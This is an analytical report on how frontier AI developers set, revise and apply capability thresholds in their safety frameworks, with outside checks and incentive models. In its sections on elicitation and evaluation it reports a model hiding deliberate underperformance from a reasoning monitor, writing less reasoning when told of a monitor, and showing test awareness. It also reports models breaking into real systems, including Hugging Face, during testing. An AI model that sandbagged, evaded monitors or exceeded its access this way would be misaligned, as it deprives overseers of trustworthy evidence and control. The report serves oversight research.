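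Precaution solves the immediate problem, because the safeguards are in place whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI took this approach when it treated Astra as High in biology, while noting that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. One drawback is that safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, as OpenAI warned Astra's users. Another is that precaution may not persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, but "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument.

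### Declaring a threshold not crossed

Declaring that a model is below a threshold is even harder, because the developer has to show that a capability is absent. OpenAI regards its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better prompt or more time might bring out more. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a program that monitored its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but not that it tends to do so on its own. Still, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behavior reliably.

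In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised not to rely on those judgments alone, and to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports would be much like the one required if a model crossed the threshold.

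OpenAI made a similar determination about Astra. It rates a model High in AI self-improvement if the model has the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. The system card of September 3 put Astra below this level, and three days later OpenAI announced its automated research intern. The two statements are consistent, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI supported them with different evidence. It placed Astra below the threshold based on tests such as 41 real bugs from its own research, of which Astra solved 78%. For the intern, it described how agents had changed its researchers' work. That description fits the threshold's wording better, because the threshold concerns a model's effect on researchers, but the system card's self-improvement section doesn't use this kind of evidence.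 A High rating would have added no new requirements this time, because it called only for security controls that OpenAI already needed for Astra's biology rating.

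## Rewriting thresholds as models approach them

OpenAI classified Astra under a framework it had already promised to rewrite. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks several times. Some revisions clarified or tightened rules, while others loosened or abandoned them, in a few cases shortly before the developer would have had to comply.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The table shows the main changes since then.

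| Version | Earlier rule | New rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test every six months | Loosened |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Relax safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe | May relax them if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Loosened |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI research abilities grouped together | Separate levels for automating entry-level research and for dramatically speeding up progress | Clarified |
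| 2.1, March 2025 | No separate threshold for help to state weapons programs | New threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programs | Tightened |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | No commitment to pause | Abandoned |
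| 3.0, February 2026 | Automating entry-level research calls for a safety argument | Only the higher AI research threshold remains | Abandoned |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No regular report on overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months | Tightened |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Ambiguous definition of doubled AI progress | Detailed definition | Clarified |

Before version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version and found a few lapses, including finishing its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that the extra days had improved the tests and that extending the interval to six months would prevent rushed work. The concern is reasonable, because a hurried tester may fail to bring out everything a model can do. But a short grace period would have covered a three-day delay, and six months is a long time for a new ability to go unnoticed.

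The review also found a rule that Anthropic did not know how to follow. The first policy included a sixfold safety margin so that tests would give warning well before training had scaled up enough to produce a dangerous model. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not confidently predict abilities that far ahead, and it had relied on rough forecasts instead. This looks like an honest correction, because none of its models needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards yet and so it had little to gain from weakening the rule.

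The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic excluded insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard, which concerns theft of the model, even though employees with access to the model are among the more obvious potential thieves. It called the change "a minor revision" and activated ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic may not have dropped any real protection, since its non-binding plans from October 2024 included clearance levels, a program to detect insider threats, and a requirement that several people authorize access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But the narrower wording made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

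### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the end of the pause commitment to a collective action problem. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

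Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever other companies do. Most of the more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the most dangerous models, are recommendations. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic also recommends protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Nine months earlier, it had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard.

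The main outside comparison of the old and new texts is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. They point out that the pause always had an exception for rivals. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

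The two rules would often produce the same safeguards if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, but they differ when it doesn't. The old rule required Anthropic to have a reason to lower its safeguards, while the new one requires it to match rivals only if it is confident they are following the recommendations. Because companies keep many details of their security secret, Anthropic will often be unsure, and under the new rule that uncertainty favors weaker safeguards.

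The old exception also weakens Anthropic's argument for the change. Since 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to respond if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which is close to the situation Anthropic cited for dropping the pause. Williams and Freund reply that relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They think it is better to admit that a commitment is unrealistic than to leave it in the policy and not follow it.

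They still see drawbacks. A pause would have been a convincing sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A Risk Report that finds unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway would not get the same reaction. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund were less worried than others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

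The new Risk Reports are an improvement in one respect. Anthropic must use them to explain why it decided to continue despite the risks, and they cover models that only its staff use if those models add significant risk. Version 3.1 then clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that does not restore the commitment, since a company can always choose to pause.

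### The AI research threshold

The separate threshold for automating entry-level research lasted less than eleven months. Version 3.0 removed it two weeks after Anthropic conceded, in its decision on Claude Opus 4.6, that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. The only remaining threshold for AI research was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund identify this as Anthropic's earlier measure of the higher level.

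If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic was already writing voluntary reports on sabotage, and version 3.0 added sabotage as a risk category, so the public may lose little information. But once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic no longer has to show that it has made the risk acceptable.

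Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defines the remaining threshold more precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI capabilities as a whole advance at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year:

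3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective scale in a year

Twice that rate of progress means two normal years' growth in one:

9 × 9 = 81 times as much effective scale in a year

Anthropic explained that some readers had thought doubling researchers' productivity would be enough to meet the threshold. It probably would not be, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach, but that is also the more natural reading of the February text, so "clarified" is a fair description.

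Models may be approaching this threshold too. METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate is close to double, but METR measured clearly defined tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and guess that Anthropic no longer considered these risks likely to be catastrophic. The omission of cyber operations looks worse in hindsight because, according to Axios, Anthropic had found evidence by August that its models had broken into real systems during tests. In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a change Anthropic said would make the threshold track the danger better.

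### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025.

| Earlier rule | New rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical | Two levels: High and Critical | Lower levels abandoned |
| No release of a model above Medium risk after safeguards | Release of a High-capability model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Reworded, possibly loosened |
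| Persuasion is a tracked risk | Other company policies cover persuasion | Abandoned in this framework |
| No exception for a rival's release | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Loosened |
| A report on capabilities | A separate report on safeguards as well | Tightened |

Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's old limit of "medium risk" with its new willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, but the old limit was looser than this suggests. It applied to risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the rating down to Medium. The new version rates the ability and the safeguards separately. Whether this is looser depends on how strictly OpenAI interprets "sufficiently minimize". This soon mattered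 in practice, because by June 2025 OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

OpenAI described the cut to two levels as a simplification, since each remaining level leads to specific duties. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he thought the four levels had helped people place models on a scale from no danger to critical danger. He granted that the lower levels might seem useless, because everyone had agreed that Medium-risk models were fine to release and every decent new model would be at least Medium. Without those levels, however, outsiders get less warning that a model is moving toward High.

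OpenAI adopted five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to other policies, such as its restrictions on using its products for political campaigns. A campaign that slowly changes public opinion could do great harm but fits the last criterion poorly. Mowshowitz defended treating "unknown unknowns" as a separate category of danger, which is hard to reconcile with requiring that tracked risks be measurable. Persuasion partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation among its risks.

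*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, made another early criticism, which was that OpenAI had not worked out what to do about Critical models. The framework still had no detailed Critical standard when OpenAI classified Astra the following year.

### The rival-release clause

OpenAI's exception for rivals lets it lower its requirements on four conditions. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

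The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another. If a rival has already released a model that gives novices a working recipe for a weapon, withholding a similar one may protect almost nobody. The public announcement also makes it harder for OpenAI to lower its standards quietly.

The last two conditions offer less protection than they seem to. A company that blocks 25% of dangerous requests is more protective than a rival that blocks 20%, but it still lets most of them through. Small risks can also add up across companies. If each company that relaxes its safeguards raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, each could call its own contribution minor, but ten of them would raise the chance by about five points.

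Anthropic's 2024 exception was similar, but Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the costs are comparable. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy this commitment, because it gives every developer a reason to follow the best safeguards instead of the worst.

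### The rewrite of 2026

OpenAI announced its next rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability for Astra. It gave that finding and the break-in at Hugging Face as its reasons. OpenAI had also pointed out that the 2023 framework came well before any model had such abilities.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in the 2025 framework, which required most safeguards against misuse only before release. The model that broke in was still in testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

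OpenAI tightened its practice before it had a new framework. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Comparing a new model with Sol is simpler than deciding whether it has reached High or Critical, although OpenAI still makes the comparison itself.

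It was less clear who would carry out the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety arguments it wanted for major training runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published a successor to the April 2025 framework, so the official thresholds had stayed the same while its practice had become stricter.

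OpenAI has also begun to argue for thresholds shared by several companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December 1, describes a proposal to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and to raise the limits as safeguards improve. OpenAI's reason is similar to Anthropic's, that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

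### Google DeepMind's versions

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version recommended a level of security for each threshold. It also presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later.

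The September version of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also gave more detail on models that might interfere with people's ability to correct or shut them down. These additions made the framework stricter, but its wording about the industry gave Google DeepMind more room to fall short of its own recommendations. The company's models were also getting closer to a threshold, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning level for cyberattacks that year.

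### New knowledge and broken promises

Developers wrote some of the early rules before they knew how to apply them. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 2025 OpenAI could sometimes improve a model without a major new training run, so a rule based on compute might have missed important changes. Anthropic had a similar problem with its sixfold margin. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that no one can yet meet the highest security standards. A developer that kept such rules unchanged would gain little safety from them.

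The forum post praised OpenAI for making development and release depend on test results "in a prespecified way". Someone who writes a rule years in advance does not know which models it will restrict. Once a model is near the threshold, the developer knows how each possible wording would restrict it, and can choose a convenient one without intending to cheat.

Learning more about tests can justify a new test without justifying weaker consequences for crossing a threshold. When Anthropic found that quick biology tests could no longer show whether a model was dangerous, it had good reason to look for better evidence, but that alone was not a reason to abandon the pause. Anthropic justified abandoning it with the argument about competition, though it had anticipated some version of that problem in 2023, when it wrote an exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic can fairly answer that it has since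 learned how little other companies and governments will do. Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund respond that, by this logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

A developer can make a revision easier to trust by judging the same model under the old and new rules. OpenAI did half of this in 2026 when it judged Astra by the April 2025 text two weeks after announcing the rewrite in August, even though this meant declaring the model Critical. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 by its old AI research threshold before removing that threshold, but its new policy does not require the same judgment for later models. When DeepMind tightened AlphaStar's limits between tests, it published the results from before and after the change. Anthropic could do something similar by stating in each Risk Report whether its newest model can do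 the work of an entry-level researcher.

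## Incentives and outside checks on thresholds

Grand challenges and capability thresholds involve many of the same decisions, but a developer that exaggerates its victories may not exaggerate its dangers. Someone who distrusts developers' thresholds because of their record on grand challenges is relying on an argument like this:

1. A developer that announces a completed challenge usually controls part of the test.
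2. Developers have used that control to claim more than their results supported.
3. Developers have at least as much control when they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.
4. A completed challenge brings praise, while a crossed threshold brings costs.
5. Therefore, developers will tend to declare thresholds late, just as they tend to declare challenges complete early.

### How far the record carries over

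Developers' control over their tests has varied widely. DeepMind decided little about CASP except whether to enter, while OpenAI made nearly every decision about its research intern. Developers' control over thresholds is much closer to OpenAI's control over the intern.

IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI generally reported their scores correctly, but they overstated what a score meant or stopped testing while an important question was still open. Their record is therefore a good reason to look closely at how a developer interprets its threshold tests, but a weaker reason to doubt the scores.

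A threshold leaves a developer less freedom than a grand challenge in one respect. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to measure the tracked capabilities each time it deploys a covered model, so it cannot skip a test it expects to go badly. But mistakes about thresholds are harder to notice. Gear Live published a critique the day after OpenAI announced its intern, whereas a wrong finding that a model is below a threshold attracts much less attention. Outsiders can also usually test only the released version, with its safeguards on.

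### What a crossed threshold costs

OpenAI published some direct evidence of how saying that a model may have reached a threshold can affect a developer's own research. After it said on August 7 that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it confined the model to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI reported that the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

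These figures are enough to estimate the overall effect. If a is the share of this computing power that Astra-class models used beforehand, then:

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a, so a ≈ 25%

The total therefore fell by only 0.15 × 0.592 × 25%, or about 2%, because researchers mostly switched to other models instead of stopping. The full burden on the developer was greater, since this estimate leaves out the delayed release and the work on safeguards. Still, restricting one model may burden a developer less than it seems to, and may slow its research less than the public expects.

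A danger rating can also advertise a model. If a company announces that its system can break into well-protected software, security teams and governments learn that the system is extremely capable. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) covered both the Critical rating and Brockman's opinion about AGI. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose the rating for publicity, and the company blocked most customers from using the abilities behind the rating.

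A simple model combines these incentives. Let p be the chance that a model would cause a disaster without stronger safeguards, L the developer's own loss from that disaster, C the cost of declaring the threshold crossed, and B the benefit in publicity or trust. If the safeguards would prevent the disaster, a purely self-interested developer declares the threshold crossed when:

p × L + B > C

Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million (C), a disaster would cost the developer $1 billion (L), and declaring the threshold crossed brings no publicity benefit (B). The developer declares only if the probability of a disaster without safeguards (p) is above 10%. But if the disaster would cost society as a whole $20 billion, the safeguards are worth paying for once p is above 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 10%, the developer doesn't declare the threshold crossed, although it should. A publicity benefit of $60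 million lowers its cutoff to 4%, and a benefit above $100 million would lead it to declare the threshold crossed however safe the model was.

These amounts are invented, but the model predicts that developers will readily declare a threshold crossed when the rating is cheap or flattering and will hesitate when it is expensive and embarrassing.

Some decisions were more cautious than this predicts, including Anthropic's precautionary steps in May 2025 and OpenAI's in August 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes treating models as over a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence". OpenAI's staff may sincerely fear the danger, or the company may worry more about lawsuits and regulators than about delay.

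Loss of human control fits the prediction better, because few customers would be attracted by news that a model can evade its developer's monitoring. On OpenAI's scale for this risk, a model reaches Tier 2 if it is broadly as good as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI published no tier for Astra. A self-interested company would be slowest to announce this kind of rating, but one omission cannot establish a motive, and OpenAI says it complied with the law.

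### The intern and the mid-career engineer

OpenAI's research intern and its self-improvement thresholds concern nearly the same ability, so its verdicts on them can be compared directly.

| | Research intern | High self-improvement | Critical self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, for several months |
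| Point of comparison | A skilled researcher's time | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Consequence | None under the safety framework | Stronger security | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's verdict | Reached (September 6) | GPT-6 Astra below it (September 3), GPT-6.2 Astra at it (November 17) | No model rated at this level |

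The wording can explain the two September verdicts. The intern definition and the High threshold refer to different levels of seniority. The intern definition also concerns what a system can do, while the High threshold concerns how much a model helps every researcher. A system could finish tasks that take several days but need so much supervision that it saved little time.

OpenAI also judged different things in the two cases. It rated a single model, Astra, in the system card, whereas the intern announcement described all the coding agents its researchers were using. Most of the announcement's figures ran to mid-August, when Astra was under restrictions. This makes the gap between the verdicts harder to explain, because if OpenAI's earlier models were already good enough to count as an intern, Astra was presumably better than an intern and closer to the High threshold.

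The evidence on the High threshold and the intern claim also overlapped. According to OpenAI, Astra's 78% on the test of 41 research bugs fell below the indicative threshold for High. The same score also supports the intern claim, because fixing a bug is a well-defined task and some of these bugs had taken experienced researchers days. OpenAI could reasonably require a higher score for a mid-career engineer than for an intern, but it never published a required score for the intern. With only 41 bugs, sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points in either direction, so the test could not reliably distinguish Astra from a model slightly above the threshold.

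According to OpenAI's usage figures, the median researcher's agent use came to more than $600 a day. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 a year, roughly as much as many engineers earn. This spending does not prove that the agents did an engineer's work, but it was a good reason to ask researchers how the agents' work compared with an engineer's.

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ten weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, rates Astra High for self-improvement, the first model OpenAI had publicly released at that level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging".

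The November rating is fairly weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI habitually declares thresholds late, because a High rating again brought no new requirements under the framework. A Critical rating would be a much harder test of OpenAI's willingness to declare a threshold reached, since it could stop development.

A declaration that a model has reached Critical could come late even if OpenAI were completely honest. One of the two conditions for Critical is that a model speeds up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. Three months at that pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before OpenAI could confirm that the model met the condition. OpenAI calls this condition a "lagging indicator" and offers a superhuman research scientist as the earlier sign, but the framework gives no score or test for recognizing one.

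### How a test can understate ability

A developer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous has to get the model to do its best. This is called elicitation, and it includes writing good instructions and providing useful tools, enough time and repeated attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in four tries is:

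1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

A tester who allows one try may conclude that the model usually fails, while an attacker who can try four times will usually succeed.

Time limits have a similar effect. In one of OpenAI's self-improvement tests, Astra had five hours and a single processor to improve another model. The full version allows twice as long. Five hours may be enough to compare two models, but a poor result would not show what Astra could do in several days.

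Refusals are easier to check for, because a developer can train a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI did this for its Critical biology threshold. On a test of predicting how well viruses enter cells, the version without refusals scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42, against an indicative threshold of 0.75. Their scores were also fairly close on two other tests, and both missed the thresholds. Refusals therefore explain little of the shortfall, though better tools or further training might still have raised the scores.

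Tests can also overstate ability. In another biology test, models had to pick out the working proteins from groups of five without being told how many worked. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one did, because the testers had left the phrase "single_true" in a label the models could read. OpenAI is retiring that test.

Another problem is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes it is being tested. The model might then deliberately do worse, or behave well only while someone is watching. Recognizing a test is not dangerous in itself, since people who know they are taking an exam usually try harder. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI findings that Mowshowitz quotes.

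OpenAI found that Astra can write less of its reasoning when told about a monitor. Researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and used a second program to read its written reasoning. The program caught every successful attack. When the researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything, it wrote much less and the program caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra wrote no reasoning at all for some of the successful attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack. The experiment shows that a model may reveal less when told about a monitor, but not that Astra deliberately fails tests of dangerous abilities.

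The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found another reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning. Without writing out any steps, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra had the same chance on problems that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. If the result is roughly right, Astra could recognize a simple test without leaving any written sign of it.

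Even a small amount of deliberate failure would matter. In the earlier example of a quick biology test, failing the test lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 50% to 9%. That calculation assumed that a dangerous model fails only 1% of the time. Suppose instead that 5% of dangerous models fail on purpose. The chance that a dangerous model fails becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

A harmless model still fails 10% of the time, so the chance that a model that failed is dangerous becomes:

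0.0595 / (0.0595 + 0.10) ≈ 37%

The failed test is now much less reassuring, because the model may have failed deliberately. OpenAI's framework calls for either a method that elicits the model's full ability despite deliberate failure or a cautious upper estimate of its score. OpenAI already makes such estimates for refusals, but deliberate mistakes are harder to account for because they look like ordinary ones.

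Neither problem has a close parallel in the game contests. DeepMind's engineers wanted AlphaGo to play as well as possible, and nobody had to worry that it would recognize an important match and play badly on purpose.

### Who can check a developer

Several kinds of outsiders now check developers' decisions, but with very different powers.

| Check | Who writes the threshold | Who runs the tests | Who sees the evidence | Power to overrule |
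|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Developer | Evaluator | Evaluator, as far as the developer allows | None |
| Anthropic's external review | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Reviewer, while the public sees a redacted report | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | The public sees summaries, and the state receives some reports | Fines, but no approval of releases |
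| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | The public sees the safety protocol, and the state receives incident reports | Fines, but no approval of releases |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, for risks the Code names | Developer, often with outside evaluators | European Commission, which can demand access | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after release |
| White House accord | Developer | Not yet settled | Auditors the developer hires | None, since the accord is voluntary |

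External evaluators can change a product even though they cannot block it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes one such case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Once testers had switched off the separate programs that block dangerous requests, an early version of the model rarely refused to help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. This improved OpenAI's safeguards, but SecureBio had no say in whether the model had crossed a threshold.

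Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in asking for outside judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists external review among its plans for models that reach its AI research threshold. The reviewer should be expert, candid and "disinterested". But Anthropic still decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The policy also acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts.

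California's SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the law lets developers write their own capability thresholds and mainly holds them to what they have written. A developer must publish its framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days, which makes it harder to rewrite a threshold quietly. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

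Developers can voluntarily follow the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the act has allowed the Commission to evaluate models itself if a developer's documents are inadequate or a panel of scientists issues an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model or its source code. These powers apply only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web pointed out.

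The United States had no power to block Astra's release either. An executive order from June 2026 lets developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but it rules out mandatory licensing. Brockman said the government had not asked for changes to Astra, but this is weak reassurance because OpenAI did not need the government's approval.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the White House accord to hire external auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own procedures, they could approve a decision based on a badly written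 threshold.

### Objections to outside checks

Outside testing takes time and money. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report 18 days later, on November 13. OpenAI released the model 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the review lasted about a quarter as long as the gap between the two releases. Developers can continue other work during a review, but a slower review could leave evaluators studying a model that its developer is about to replace. The expense could also favor large companies. Anthropic suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary requirements and letting one analysis cover a group of similar models.

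Developers also have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. A full account of a biology test could help someone build a weapon. These are reasons to limit what the public sees, but a few vetted reviewers could still see everything. The US government already uses classified tests to decide which models its voluntary review covers. Trade secrets are a weaker reason because the developer decides what counts as one, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment of its research.

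Evaluators' dependence on the developer is harder to fix. CASP's assessors need only a team's predictions, but an evaluator of dangerous abilities needs the model itself, preferably without its safeguards. The developer decides which version to provide, when and for how long. The UK AI Security Institute could not finish testing how well people can monitor Astra during long tasks, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

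An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may also fear losing access to that developer's next model. SecureBio and the UK institute both published unwelcome findings about OpenAI's models, even though they depend on the company for access. But the public cannot know what evaluators chose to leave out, or which organizations never received access.

Some people at the companies want stronger rules. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. In the intern announcement, OpenAI argued that the law should require companies to publicly report their progress toward self-improving AI. A reporting rule would give outsiders more to examine, but evaluators would still need permission to test an unreleased model. The Commission can evaluate a model without permission, but only after its release. A model can cause harm before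 then, while its developer is testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.
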